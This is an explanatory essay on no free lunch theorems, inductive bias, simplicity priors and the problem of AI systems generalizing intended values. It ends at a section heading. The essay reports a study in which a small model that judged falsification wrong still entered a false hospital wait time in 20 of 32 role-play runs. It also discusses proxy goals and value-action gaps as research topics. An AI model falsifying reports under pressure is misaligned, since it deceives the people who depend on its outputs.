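# No Free Lunch Theorems and the Generalization of Human Values by Learned Systems

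## Why must every learner make assumptions?

In machine learning, a computer extracts a rule from examples rather than following one written by a programmer. According to the no free lunch theorems, mathematical results dating from the 1990s, no learning method beats another on average over all possible problems. These theorems matter for AI systems because developers train a system on limited examples of good conduct and want it to keep to the same standards in cases the examples don't cover. The examples alone don't determine what the system will do in those cases, and much of the argument over the theorems concerns what else does and whether anyone may rely on it.

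### Three data points and many rules

An unknown rule takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0?

The puzzle comes from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026). Most people would guess 0, because the rule "return the input unchanged" fits all three examples. But so does the cubic rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, with 19 counting as 0, 20 as 1 and so on. At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the input comes back unchanged. At 0 the rule gives −352, which wraps round to 9.

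Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and each could go to any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the examples. Exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to 0, and the same fraction send 0 to 9. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible rules fit the data and the data give no reason to choose among them.

A learner is a procedure that takes a set of labeled examples, called the training set, and returns a function for labeling new cases. The target function is the true rule that the learner should recover. Off-training-set error is the share of inputs outside the training set that the returned function labels wrongly. Suppose the target is the copying rule and the learner returns the cubic. The two agree only where one of the brackets is zero, which is at the training inputs 4, 8 and 11. The learner therefore has a perfect training score and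 an off-training-set error of 100 percent.

A rule from a small family of candidates is less likely to fit the data by luck, but insisting on a small family does not by itself exclude the cubic. The straight-line rules, ax + b, form a family of 361 that includes the copying rule, but the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also number 361 and include the cubic. This second family looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it knowing the answers. Formally, though, the two families have equal standing, and if the target is the cubic, a learner that assumes a straight line will fail.

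When two functions both fit the training data, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it chooses. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. "Bias" in this sense does not imply unfairness or error. Mitchell concluded that a learner without bias can only repeat its training examples, so it cannot make predictions about new cases. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) restates his argument.

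A bias can be a restriction, as when a learner considers only straight lines, or a preference, as when it considers every candidate but favors some. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes how neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, have both. A network's architecture fixes which functions it can express. Usually many of those functions fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

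Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model of evolution to test whether a learner could get its bias from experience and so avoid assuming anything. In the model, each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function from the numbers 0–18 to the numbers 0–18. Every day the creatures receive one input, and any that fail to return it unchanged die. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have functions that copy those three numbers. How many of them survive a new input on the fourth day depends on the initial population. If simple functions were more common than others, many survive. If all functions were equally common, a function's outputs on the old inputs are unrelated to its output on the new one, so one in nineteen survives, the same rate as for blind guessing.

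David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience supports predictions only if the future resembles the past, and that any attempt to prove this resemblance from experience already assumes it. No free lunch theorems are a version of Hume's problem of induction for settings where one can count the possible futures.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) conclude from the theorems that a procedure which takes in only data must have an inductive bias built in. They reject the broader sceptical reading, held by some, that all learning algorithms are equivalent and none is better justified than the rest. On their view, many standard methods let the user supply the bias explicitly as a second input alongside the data, and one can then judge the method by how well it does given that choice. Unlike the sceptical reading, this one leaves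 room to investigate why learning works, by examining which biases learners have and whether those suit the task.

### Measuring simplicity

Simplicity is the most commonly proposed good bias. The copying rule seems simpler than the cubic, so a learner with a simplicity bias (an inductive bias toward functions of low complexity on some stated measure) would choose it, provided that the measure also ranks it as simpler.

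The standard theoretical measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given object. Compare two strings of 10,000 binary digits. One is "01" repeated 5,000 times, which a program of a few words can print. The other records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that among strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

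Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a constant. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for a string gives a LISP program for the same string, longer by the length of the compiler. That length is the same for every string, and the argument also works in the other direction, so the choice of language hardly matters for long strings.

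*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that the constant can matter a great deal for short strings. In the number puzzle, all 19 outputs of either rule can be written out in about 81 bits, far less than the length of a realistic compiler, so the constant outweighs any difference between the rules. In a language that had the cubic as a one-symbol command, the cubic would be the simpler of the two. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for any set of preferences among functions, there is a coding scheme under which the preferred functions have the shortest descriptions. An appeal to simplicity therefore means nothing until someone specifies a language and justifies the choice. Moreover, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so researchers who want numbers use stand-ins such as the size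 of a compressed file.

### Fresh draws and shifted cases

How well a good test score predicts a learner's performance on new cases depends on where those cases come from. Some are fresh draws from the same source as the training data. Others arrive after a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets later.

Suppose the learner that wrongly settled on the cubic rule got its examples from a source that supplies 4, 8 or 11 in 99 draws out of 100. The learner errs on only 1 percent of fresh draws from that source, so it will do very well on any ordinary test. If the source then changes so that all 19 numbers come up equally often, the same function errs 84 percent of the time. Its off-training-set error was 100 percent throughout, but this was hard to notice because the old source rarely supplied the other 16 numbers.

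Most mathematical guarantees in machine learning assume that training cases and new cases come independently from one unchanging source. Under that assumption, they show when low error on the training cases predicts low error on new ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, so Hume's problem remains. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that such guarantees hold only for the same source and the same measure of error. Their example is a cow detector trained and tested on photographs of cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand.

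Once the source changes, the guarantee needs a further assumption about how the old and new cases relate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as with the cow on sand. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, as when cows become rarer but look the same as before. In concept shift, the rule itself changes. A learner that handles one kind may fail at another, and no method handles all three without assumptions.

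Intended values are the standards of conduct that the people training a system want it to follow, including in cases they did not supply. They are mostly tested on shifted cases, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, retells an old parable of the field that shows how a system can fail such a test. A classifier learned to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did extremely well on pictures held back from training but poorly on new ones, because the empty woods had been photographed on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, and the classifier was measuring brightness. Brightness was a proxy, a rule that agrees with the intended one on the training data and differs from it elsewhere. Soares imagines the same mistake with values. Suppose a system is given examples of happy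 people, rated high, and of pointless suffering, rated low. The ratings fit "people should flourish", but they also fit "there should be many human-shaped things that proclaim happiness", which puppets could satisfy. It might not occur to anyone to include a puppet with a low rating.

More thorough testing would catch some proxies of this kind, but some situations cannot be tested. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, points out that a system's values matter most when it could do catastrophic harm, and nobody can safely stage such a situation. Other situations do not exist yet. Developers cannot, for example, observe how a system behaves once someone has cured cancer, or once its own intelligence has grown substantially. The more capable the system, the fewer situations are safe to try. Carlsmith does not think this makes the problem hopeless. People trust old friends not to kill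 them without ever having given them the chance, and a system has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet.

Less dramatic shifts are routine. Developers may train a model mainly in conversation and then connect it to scaffolds, software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats good behavior after that change as a separate and neglected assumption. According to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), standard training shapes behavior fairly reliably on cases like those in training, but researchers have repeatedly been surprised by what models do on other cases.

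Some failures to follow human values occur without any distribution shift. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a driving system that learns by imitating people. It can improve its average score by matching them more closely on wide, empty roads while getting worse at rare hazards, because those hazards contribute so little to the average.

### Three meanings of "learning human values"

The phrase covers three achievements, each with its own target function, and evidence about one often passes for evidence about another.

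Preference inference means working out what people want from their behavior. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes its most demanding version, which is to recover a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that captures what humans care about. A system that imitates people can at best match them, but one that correctly inferred their goals could achieve those goals better than they can. However, people make mistakes, and their behavior alone does not show which actions were mistakes.

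Judgment prediction means answering moral questions as people would. The target is a function from described cases to human verdicts, and anyone can check a model against it by asking people for their verdicts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared language models with human verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that the models reproduced the human pattern only where people largely agreed, with the match deteriorating sharply where they were divided. In divided cases the target is a spread of opinion, so no single label is right.

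The remaining achievement is to acquire dispositions that govern the system's own conduct. The system must learn a function from situations to actions, and knowing the right answer is not enough. Soares draws a comparison with natural selection, noting that people understand that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. This distinction between knowing and acting was central to a dispute over GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* took the model's sensible answers to ethical questions as evidence that specifying human values is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, had suggested. According to the essay, those researchers replied that the hard part had always been making a system care. The essay does not claim that GPT-4 cares, so the remaining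 dispute is mainly about what the researchers had predicted.

Experiments can now measure a model's judgment and its conduct separately. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested small open models on 248 scenarios, each written in two versions. One version asks what a person in the story should do, and the other puts the model in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital employee named Dana can save three jobs, including her own, by reporting an average wait of 29 minutes when the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when acting as Dana, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs. Across all the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five.

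The model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to act by giving a single letter, which weakens the comparison. Letting it reason about the stakes before acting narrowed the gap. But this difference in format can't fully explain the gap, which was smaller in matched scenarios that had the same difference but no pressure. The gap also depended on training. Of two models built on the same Llama-3.1 weights, the test detected a gap in Meta's version but not in the Allen Institute's Tulu 3.

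Larger models show a related mismatch. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked ten frontier models about their values in a questionnaire and then had them choose among responses in 3,000 scenarios drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between the values the models reported and the values their choices expressed was only 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the 55 human participants.

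## What do the no free lunch theorems prove?

Of the functions that fit the examples in the number puzzle, as many send 0 to 9 as send 0 to 0. In the 1990s, two researchers generalized this kind of counting to all learners and all target functions. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) showed that a learner that does better than chance in some situations must do worse than chance, by an equal amount, in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave a broader version, in which "as many" targets favor one learner as favor the other, for any two learners. Schaffer had worked from a preprint of Wolpert's paper. Wolpert credits the computer scientist David Haussler with the name "no free lunch".

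### The theorem and a short proof

The simplest case has a finite number n of inputs and two labels, 0 and 1, so there are 2^n possible target functions. A training set covers some of the inputs and leaves out at least one. If every target function counts equally, every learner's average off-training-set error is 1/2.

The proof starts with any input x outside the training set and pairs each target with the one that differs from it only at x. Both targets in a pair give the same training set, so the learner returns the same function for both, and its label at x is right for one and wrong for the other. The learner is therefore wrong at x on exactly half of all targets. The same is true at every other unseen input, so its average error over the unseen inputs is one half.

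The proof doesn't depend on how the learner reaches its answer. With two possible labels, a neural network, a coin flip and a rule designed to contradict the evidence all have an average error of one half. With more labels, the average error changes, but it is still equal for all learners. In the number puzzle, which has 19 possible outputs, it is 18/19. Wolpert's statement also covers noisy targets, which assign probabilities to labels, and learners that do the same.

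### Four inputs and sixteen labelings

Suppose there are four inputs, A, B, C and D, and each is labeled 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible targets. In the training set, A and B are both labeled 0. Four targets remain possible, one for each way of labeling C and D. One learner continues the run of zeros and predicts 0 for both. Another reverses the pattern and predicts 1 for both. A third predicts 0 for C and 1 for D.

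| True labels of C and D | Accuracy of "all zeros" | Accuracy of "all ones" | Accuracy of "0 for C, 1 for D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each column contains one perfect score, one score of zero and two of 50 percent, in a different order. A learner's inductive bias determines which labelings it gets right, but not how many. The other twelve targets fall into three groups of four, one for each of the other ways to label A and B, and the same arithmetic applies to each group.

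Adjusting guesses to past outcomes doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing strategies. Every strategy makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one.

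### What the conditions contribute

The tie depends on counting only unseen inputs. If all four inputs in the example count, a learner that remembers the two training labels averages 75 percent over the 16 targets, because it gets those two right every time and the other two half the time. A learner that answers 1 to everything, even to inputs it has just seen labeled 0, averages 50 percent. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, regards neither way of counting as right or wrong. He uses off-training-set error, which counts only unseen inputs, to separate generalizing from remembering.

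The theorems also require that the choice of training inputs reveal nothing about the labels of the other inputs. A teacher who points out every input labeled 1 and no others has in effect told the learner that the rest are labeled 0.

The theorem also depends on how error is measured. It holds when every wrong label counts equally, but it can fail when near misses count less. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and error is the squared difference between the guess and the true label. Averaged over all targets, a learner that always guesses 1 has an error of 2/3 per unseen input, while one that always guesses 0 has an error of 5/3. Wolpert examined distinctions of this kind in a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

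Most of the controversy is about the equal weighting of targets. Under equal weights, the labels of unseen inputs are as unpredictable as tosses of a fair coin. If 999,999 of a million inputs have turned out to be labeled 0, two targets remain, one labeling the last input 0 and the other labeling it 1, and they have equal weight. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a 1995 reply to Schaffer, accepts the theorem but argues that adding up performance over all targets, without regard to how probable each one is, matters only in a uniformly random universe. Nothing can be learned in such a universe, so no learner outperforms the others there.

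### How the theorem fits with learning guarantees

Learning theory contains proofs that some learners are better than others, which seem to contradict the no free lunch theorems. Suppose a learner has a list of 1,000 candidate rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on 100,000 examples, drawn independently from one source. By a standard bound, its expected error on new examples from that source exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln 1,000 / 200,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the target. A learner that picks the rule with the most training errors comes within the same margin of the worst rule on the list. Yet when all possible targets are weighted equally, both learners are wrong about unseen inputs half the time.

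This often can't be due to the difference between fresh draws, which can repeat training inputs, and unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the difference is often negligible. For example, 40 yes-or-no features give about a trillion possible inputs. If all are equally likely and the learner has seen fewer than a million examples, the expected error rates on fresh draws and on unseen inputs differ by less than one in a million.

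Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the puzzle differently. Under equal weights, the best and worst rules on the list both have an error rate very close to one half, so coming close to the best rule is easy but useless. The guarantee is useful only if the list contains a good rule, which the guarantee can't ensure.

For a similar reason, Wolpert showed that a low training error, a large training set and a restricted family of rules do not together imply a probably low off-training-set error without an assumption about targets. If all targets are equally likely, a rule from a short list will almost never fit 100,000 examples well. A rule that does fit them does so by chance, and its error on unseen inputs still averages one half.

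### A task that defeats each learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a no free lunch theorem whose statement involves no average over targets. Here a task is a source of labeled examples. For any learner for two-label problems, and any training set size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some function performs without error, but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a function with error above 1/8. Another learner succeeds at the same task, such as one that ignores its data and always returns the correct function.

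Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalized the proof so that a computer could check it. The proof takes any 2m inputs and considers every possible way to label them. Each labeling gives a task that draws those inputs with equal probability. A training set of m examples leaves at least m of the inputs unseen, and by the pairing argument the learner's error on those averages 1/2 over all the labelings. Since the unseen inputs make up at least half of the total, the learner's average error on all 2m inputs is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 for at least one labeling. On that task, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise the expected error would be less than (1/7 × 1) + (6/7 × 1/8) = 1/4.

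With 40 yes-or-no features, the limit on m allows any training set of fewer than about 550 billion examples. Hirata shows that the theorem holds for training sets of every finite size if the number of possible inputs is infinite.

Unlike the result by Wolpert and Schaffer, this one counts errors over all inputs, seen and unseen, as most of learning theory does. The proof uses equal weights only to show that a bad labeling exists. It also reaches a different conclusion, that no learner succeeds at every task that some learner can do. This leaves open whether one learner succeeds at many more tasks than another. Results by Gordon Belot, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, show that some methods can be better than others even when no method is best. In predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, on several definitions of success, for every computable method there is another that succeeds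 wherever the first does and on further sequences as well.

The task that defeats a given learner may never come up in practice. Most labelings of a large set of inputs have no pattern, and a learner that failed only on those would lose little. But some tasks that defeat a learner do have a pattern. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every prediction algorithm, there is a sequence that a computer program can generate but that the algorithm predicts badly.

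### The version for search

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) extends the idea to search, where the aim is to find an input that gives an objective function a low value. A search method chooses each new input based on the inputs it has already tried and the values it observed. The theorem assumes finitely many inputs and possible values, and it doesn't count repeat visits to the same input. Summed over all possible objective functions, the probability of observing any particular sequence of m values is the same for every method. Any measure of success that depends only on those values, such as the lowest one found, therefore has the same average for every method. For example, a method that moves toward lower values does no better on average at finding the lowest value than one that moves toward higher values or at random. This is because, when all objective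 functions count equally, the values already observed carry no information about the next one. The theorem ignores computing time and doesn't cover methods such as branch and bound, which use the way the objective function scores partial solutions.

### Common misstatements

From the start, Wolpert rejected the common reading that all learners do equally well on actual problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote his 1996 statement that he was making no claim that all algorithms are equivalent "in practice, in the real world". A learner's expected error on actual problems is the sum, over all targets, of the probability of each target times the learner's error on it. Wolpert (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020) says that performance depends on how well the learner is "aligned" with the distribution of problems. In the four-input example, suppose that after two zeros the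 labeling 0, 0 has a probability of 70 percent and each of the other three has 10 percent. The learner that continues the run then has an expected accuracy of 80 percent, the one that expects a reversal 20 percent, and the third 50 percent.

Knowing that the real world isn't uniform is also not enough to tell us which learner will do better. If the 70 percent belonged to the labeling 1, 1, the learner that expects a reversal would be the one scoring 80 percent. Wolpert and Macready grant that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution of problems, but they argue that the existence of structure alone doesn't justify choosing a particular method. Someone has to know what the structure is and choose the method accordingly. A method can still work well without this justification if it happens to suit the problems.

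The theorems don't imply that each domain needs its own hand-built method, which is another common claim. Course notes from the University of Washington make a weaker and reasonable claim, that the theorem is part of the reason there are so many learning algorithms. With 40 yes-or-no features there are 2^(2^40) possible targets, and only a tiny share of them are ones anybody will ever want to learn. If those few have something in common, perhaps simplicity, a single learner could do well on all of them and badly on targets that never come up. General procedures do sometimes work across fields. Stacking, a technique from statistics and machine learning, uses data to learn how best to combine the predictions of other methods. Wolpert reports that when researchers applied it to predicting links in networks, it outperformed 203 alternative algorithms.

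The theorems also don't imply that a learner with a record of success must start to fail. In what Schaffer calls "conservation", the failures that offset a learner's successes lie on other targets, which may never occur. Suppose the learner that continues the run of zeros is right about C. Two labelings remain, one with D as 0 and one with D as 1, so under equal weights it has an even chance of being right about D. Wolpert makes a similar point with two professors who design search methods. Professor Smith's methods have mostly beaten Professor Jones's so far. There are as many possible universes in which Smith's lead reverses as universes in which it continues, so betting on either professor requires some assumption about universes. Likewise, if a trained system has acted as its developers intended in every test, the theorems alone give no reason to expect either good or bad behavior in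 the next untested case.

### Wolpert's later account

In his later papers, Wolpert treats the uniform average as a mathematical tool. He denies that the theorems assume all targets are equally likely in reality, or that they recommend the uniform distribution as a description of ignorance. His "main message" is now about all possible distributions over targets, each of which specifies how probable each target is. If these distributions all count equally, a learner that beats another under some of them does correspondingly worse under the rest.

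The proof reduces to the original theorem. With only two targets, a distribution gives one probability p and the other 1 − p. If every p between 0 and 1 counts equally, each target has an average probability of one half, which is the same as weighting the two targets equally. The same symmetry holds for any finite number of targets.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this leaves a similar difficulty, because counting all distributions equally also needs justification. Wolpert argued in 1996 that the users of a learner must show that the true distribution suits it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald place the burden of proof on whoever asserts that all learners are equivalent. They also doubt that the universe has any objective distribution that generates learning problems. Their objection to equivalence seems right, but the pairing proof also yields the weaker conclusion, which needs no weights,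 that for every learner and every unseen input, some target fits all the data and makes the learner wrong on that input.

Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, the standard way to choose among learners. The simplest version holds back part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation picks the one with the most errors. Suppose one candidate always predicts the more common training label and the other always predicts the less common one. If the training labels are all 0, cross-validation picks the first candidate and predicts 0 for every unseen input, while anti-cross-validation predicts 1. If the unseen labels are all 1, anti-cross-validation is right every time, and under equal weights this target counts as much as the all-zero target.

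No sensible scientist would use anti-cross-validation, so scientists evidently rely on some assumption about which targets are more likely. Wolpert observes that this assumption is very hard to write down and that nobody disputes it, although scientists often argue about preferences for smooth or simple functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this less mysterious. If the data are independent draws from one source and there are not too many candidates, cross-validation performs close to the best candidate and anti-cross-validation close to the worst. A source that often supplied ones would almost never produce a long training set of zeros, so for anti-cross-validation to succeed after such a training set, the sample must be a freak or the source must change. Intended values are mostly tested after a distribution shift, when this defense of cross-validation no longer applies.

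The theorems also allow what Wolpert calls free lunches. They compare learners only by their averages, and two learners with the same average can still differ on individual targets. According to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest. If it were better by one percentage point on 90 of 100 targets, for example, it would have to be worse by an average of nine points on the other ten.

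Methods for combining forecasts exploit this asymmetry. Someone who hears several forecasters each day can weight them by their past success so that, over a long run, the combined forecast does almost as well as the best of them, whatever the sequence of events. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has argued that guarantees like this one solve Hume's problem, but Wolpert disagrees. Averaged over all possible sequences of 0s and 1s, the combined forecast is right half the time, like every other method. It never does much worse than any of the forecasters, while each of them may do much worse than it, but it does slightly worse than they do on many other sequences. Standard Bayesian decision theory ranks options by their averages, so it gives no reason to prefer the combined forecast for its protection against heavy losses. Even someone who values that protection gains little from the guarantee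 unless at least one of the forecasters is good.

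## Do the theorems rule out general-purpose learning?

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports that some people dismiss worries about artificial general intelligence because they think the theorems show that no machine could be good at learning in general. They argue that a generally intelligent system would have to beat chance on every kind of problem, and that this is impossible because all learners perform equally well on average over all problems, so a learner that does better on some must do worse on others.

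The argument proves too much, because it would also rule out human intelligence. People learn languages, trades and sciences that their distant ancestors never met, and the pairing proof applies to people too, however they arrive at a guess. It therefore covers everyday human reasoning even if that reasoning doesn't follow the kind of rule the theorems concern, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe as an exact rule that takes in data and returns a conclusion. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that the theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile, which contradicts our experience".

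In the theorems, "every kind of problem" includes every possible labeling, whereas a general learner in the ordinary sense only has to handle problems that come up in one universe. AISafety.info predicts that artificial systems will exploit the structure of our universe much more effectively than people do. This prediction is consistent with the theorems, but they don't support it.

### What equal weights assume

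Under equal weights, which may seem neutral, seen cases would provide no evidence about unseen ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that even after 1,000 years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

The assumption of equal weights looks even stranger for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Schurz, the defender of combined forecasts, pointed out (as cited by Sterkenburg and Grünwald) that equal weights imply with probability 1 that the two digits are equally common in the long run and that no computer program can generate the sequence. Someone who adopts equal weights as a description of the world is therefore certain, before seeing any data, that the world has no computable pattern.

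Unequal probabilities don't always make some learners better than others. In the four-input example, A and B both have the label 0, and the learner has to predict C and D. Suppose the labelings 0, 0 and 1, 1 have a probability of 40 percent each and the two mixed labelings 10 percent each. C and D probably have the same label, but each is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so every learner averages 50 percent accuracy. Lattimore and Hutter mention a general result of this kind, that some unequal distributions are symmetrical enough for all learners to perform equally well.

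Other weights do separate the learners. The table below repeats the earlier one with weights of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4.

| True labels of C and D | Weight | Accuracy of "all zeros" | Accuracy of "all ones" | Accuracy of "0 for C, 1 for D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 1/8 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/8 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

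Expected accuracy on the unseen labels rises from 0.5 to 0.625 for the learner that continues the run of zeros and falls to 0.375 for the one that predicts a reversal. No learner can do better than 0.625 here, because each of the two unseen labels is 0 with probability 5/8.

Suppose a code describes the labeling 0, 0, 0, 0 in one bit, the half-and-half labeling 0, 0, 1, 1 in two bits, and the two irregular labelings in three bits each. If a labeling's weight halves with every bit of its description, the weights are those in the table. But another code could describe 0, 0, 1, 1 in one bit and 0, 0, 0, 0 in two, and the first two learners would then swap scores.

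### Weighting targets by simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter apply the same rule to all computer programs. Their weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A prior is the weight each possibility has before any data arrive. In this one, the probability of a string is the chance that a general-purpose computer's output begins with that string when coin tosses supply its program. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so strings with short programs get most of the weight.

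Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under this prior, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below one half. In their setup, the inputs are all the strings of n bits, and the training set contains all but a fixed number k of them. If every training label is 1, their learner predicts 1 for the unseen inputs. Otherwise it predicts all zeros or all ones, whichever is better on average under the prior, so its expected error in those cases is at most one half. The learner does better than one half overall because of a single target, the function that labels every input 1. One short program computes that function for any n, so its prior weight never falls below a fixed amount. The other targets that fit an all-ones training set have exceptions among the k unseen inputs, and their weight shrinks toward zero as n grows.

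Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". It establishes that the tie breaks, but the margin may be tiny.

Their second, more useful result concerns a learner that always returns the simplest function that fits the training data. Suppose the training set is a small random share θ of n inputs, and the inputs are easy to describe. The learner's error on the remaining inputs is then at most about 2K/(θn), where K is the complexity of the target in bits. With a million inputs, a tenth of them in the training set, and a target that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 2 percent. A patternless target would take about a million bits, and the formula would then give 2,000 percent, which doesn't constrain the error because it can't exceed 100 percent anyway.

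The proof uses the learner's errors to compress the description of its training set. A randomly chosen training set has no short description. Because the learner fits its training data perfectly, any input it gets wrong must lie outside the training set, so comparing the target with the learner's function reveals some of the inputs that were left out. If there were many errors and both functions had short programs, this would give the training set a shorter description than a random choice can have, so there must be few errors when the programs are short. The factor of 2 comes from counting both functions, since the learner's function is at most as complex as the target.

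No one can run this learner, because no program can find the simplest fitting function in every case. The result also depends on how the training data were chosen. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 and label each with its first bit. If the training set is the first eight strings, all its labels are 0, and the simplest fitting rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. With a training set chosen by coin tosses, the learner would very likely have found the right rule. (With so few inputs, the outcome depends on the programming language, but Lattimore and Hutter say that this problem disappears with more than about 1,000 inputs.) The failure is a small example of distribution shift, and it happens even though the target is about as simple as possible.

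### Do the labels in real datasets compress?

A prior that favors short programs helps only if actual targets have short programs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they do by treating a trained classifier as a way of compressing labels. Suppose the classifier gives each possible label a probability. A label with a probability of 1/2 then takes one bit to record, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A good classifier gives the true labels high probabilities, so the full list takes few bits to record. Recovering the labels from the inputs also requires the classifier, so its length counts too.

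Random labels can't be compressed, which leads to a new no free lunch theorem. Take n inputs with uniformly random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

Here CE(p) is the cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the true labels low probabilities. Random guessing has a cross-entropy of ln C. K(p) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the classifier, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The inequality limits any classifier's improvement on guessing to roughly the classifier's length. For a million random binary labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save only about 10,000 of the million bits, or 1 percent.

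Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one is about how well a classifier fits the given labels, not how it performs on unseen inputs. A network can memorize a million random labels without violating the theorem, because describing such a network takes about a million bits.

The same reasoning works in reverse as a test of real data. If a classifier and the information still needed to recover the labels together take fewer bits than a plain list of the labels, the labels have a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues tried this with small neural networks on tables of data from a public collection, and with image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. For the photographs, they counted the label information, the compressed network, and the code needed to run it. On most of the tables and both photograph sets, the total was well below the length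 of the plain list. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the probability that a random string has a description 100 bits shorter than itself is at most 2^−99.

This is strong evidence against equal weights for these datasets. It is weaker evidence about problems in general, since people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. Compressible labels also don't guarantee good predictions. In the example with sixteen strings, one short rule gives all the labels, but the learner still fails on every unseen string.

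Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a program can choose the learner for each problem. Suppose it tries 100 million models and keeps the one with the fewest errors on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculate a probability above 99 percent that the chosen model's error on fresh examples from the same source will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error on the held-back ones. The program and its 100 million candidates make up one automatic learner. They conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which biases to build into models. Their separate experiments suggest that networks share the preference for simplicity.

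### Solomonoff induction as a universal answer

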